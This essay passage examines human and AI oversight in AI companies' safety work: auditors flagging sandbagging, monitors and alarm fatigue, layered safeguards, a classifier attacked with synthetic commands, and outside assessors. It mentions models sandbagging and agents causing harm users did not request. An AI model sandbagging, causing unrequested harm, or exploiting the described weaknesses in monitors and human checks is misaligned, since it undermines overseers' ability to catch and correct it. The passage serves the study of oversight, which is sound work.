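If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contained sandbagging, such an auditor would flag 80 of them, along with 495 that contain none. Staff would have 575 transcripts to read instead of 10,000, but about six in seven would be false alarms. Long runs of harmless cases seem to have worn down the testers' attention. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not yet good enough where people need to catch nearly every case.

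#### Whether habits of checking spread among staff

The weakest premise is that checking habits spread among employees of AI companies. No published study has traced such a habit from one employee to another. The evidence from other professions is also weak, because the Microsoft study did not measure checking and radiologists in one department may have developed the same habits independently.

Staff at AI companies could copy each other's habits either more or less than people elsewhere. They can talk openly about using AI, so good and bad habits are easier to see. But they also have plenty of first-hand evidence of how models fail, and people with their own evidence depend less on what colleagues believe. Automated approval also leaves less to copy, because newcomers rarely see how senior colleagues answer approval prompts. Newcomers can still pick up whether colleagues read finished work,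 how much access they give an agent, and how quickly they dismiss an alarm.

If fatigue, deadlines or a shared default lead everybody to skip the same check, the safeguard weakens just as much as if they had copied one another. The remedy is different, though. A respected senior colleague who visibly checks AI output could improve a habit that spreads by example, but would do little for people who skip checks because they have 50 more alarms to clear that morning.

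#### AI output in safety tests

AI systems already do part of the safety work. OpenAI's monitoring relies on models that review other models, and the company has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them.

Part of Anthropic's evidence for auto mode also came from a model, which graded the harm in sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. People may choose manual approval for riskier work, which could explain some of the gap. The grading model may also miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The experiment with paid testers doesn't have this second weakness, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

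METR noticed a related fault in one of the models it used for analysis during its investigation, which often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR reported this alongside its findings, so other researchers could see which parts of the work it did not fully trust. It is much less clear how closely employees inside AI companies check AI-run safety tests.

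#### Several safeguards and one habit

A hypothetical company has three safeguards: an AI-run safety test whose results a researcher reads, a monitor that raises alarms for staff to sort through, and a review before release. If each catches 90% of serious problems, and they fail independently, one serious problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If people become careless about one safeguard and it catches only 60%, the figure rises to four in 1,000. If they become equally careless about all three, it rises to 64 in 1,000.

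Real safeguards vary more than that. Running a model without an internet connection restricts it whether or not anyone is paying attention, and Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The staff who monitor models may also have stricter norms than the researchers who build them. The conclusion is therefore plausible for safeguards that end with a person reading something, but weak for others.

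Replacing people with one automated check creates a different shared weakness, because a command that gets past the classifier in one session may get past it in thousands. But a fix also reaches every session, so it works faster than training could change every user's habits. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

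### What outside inspectors add

Outsiders don't share a team's deadlines or owe its members favours, so they are less likely to adopt its norms. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, in which Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, for a first phase of evaluations inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

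The difference in access especially affects what assessors can learn about norms. They can learn how a monitor works from documents and code, but to find out whether staff take its alarms seriously, they would have to sit with staff as the alarms come in or see records of what staff did next. Assessors with a thousand long transcripts to read also have to rely on AI to read them, so they need their own habits for checking its work.

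### What nobody has measured

OpenAI has begun to publish reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) described the company's tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. All of these measure models. No published study has measured what share of errors the staff of an AI company catch in the AI output they supervise, whether that share differs between teams, or whether it changes when someone joins a more careful team. No one has published how often staff dismiss an alarm that turns out to be real.

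The companies could find out whether people who change teams adopt their new colleagues' standard of checking. Anthropic has already planted dangerous commands in the prompts of more than 1,000 testers. It could also plant harmless errors in the test results and summaries that its own researchers read, and see how well people catch them after changing teams. Staff would need to know that such errors exist, though not where, and somebody would have to remove any they missed before other work depended on them. The auditors that the six companies are about to hire could ask for this test.
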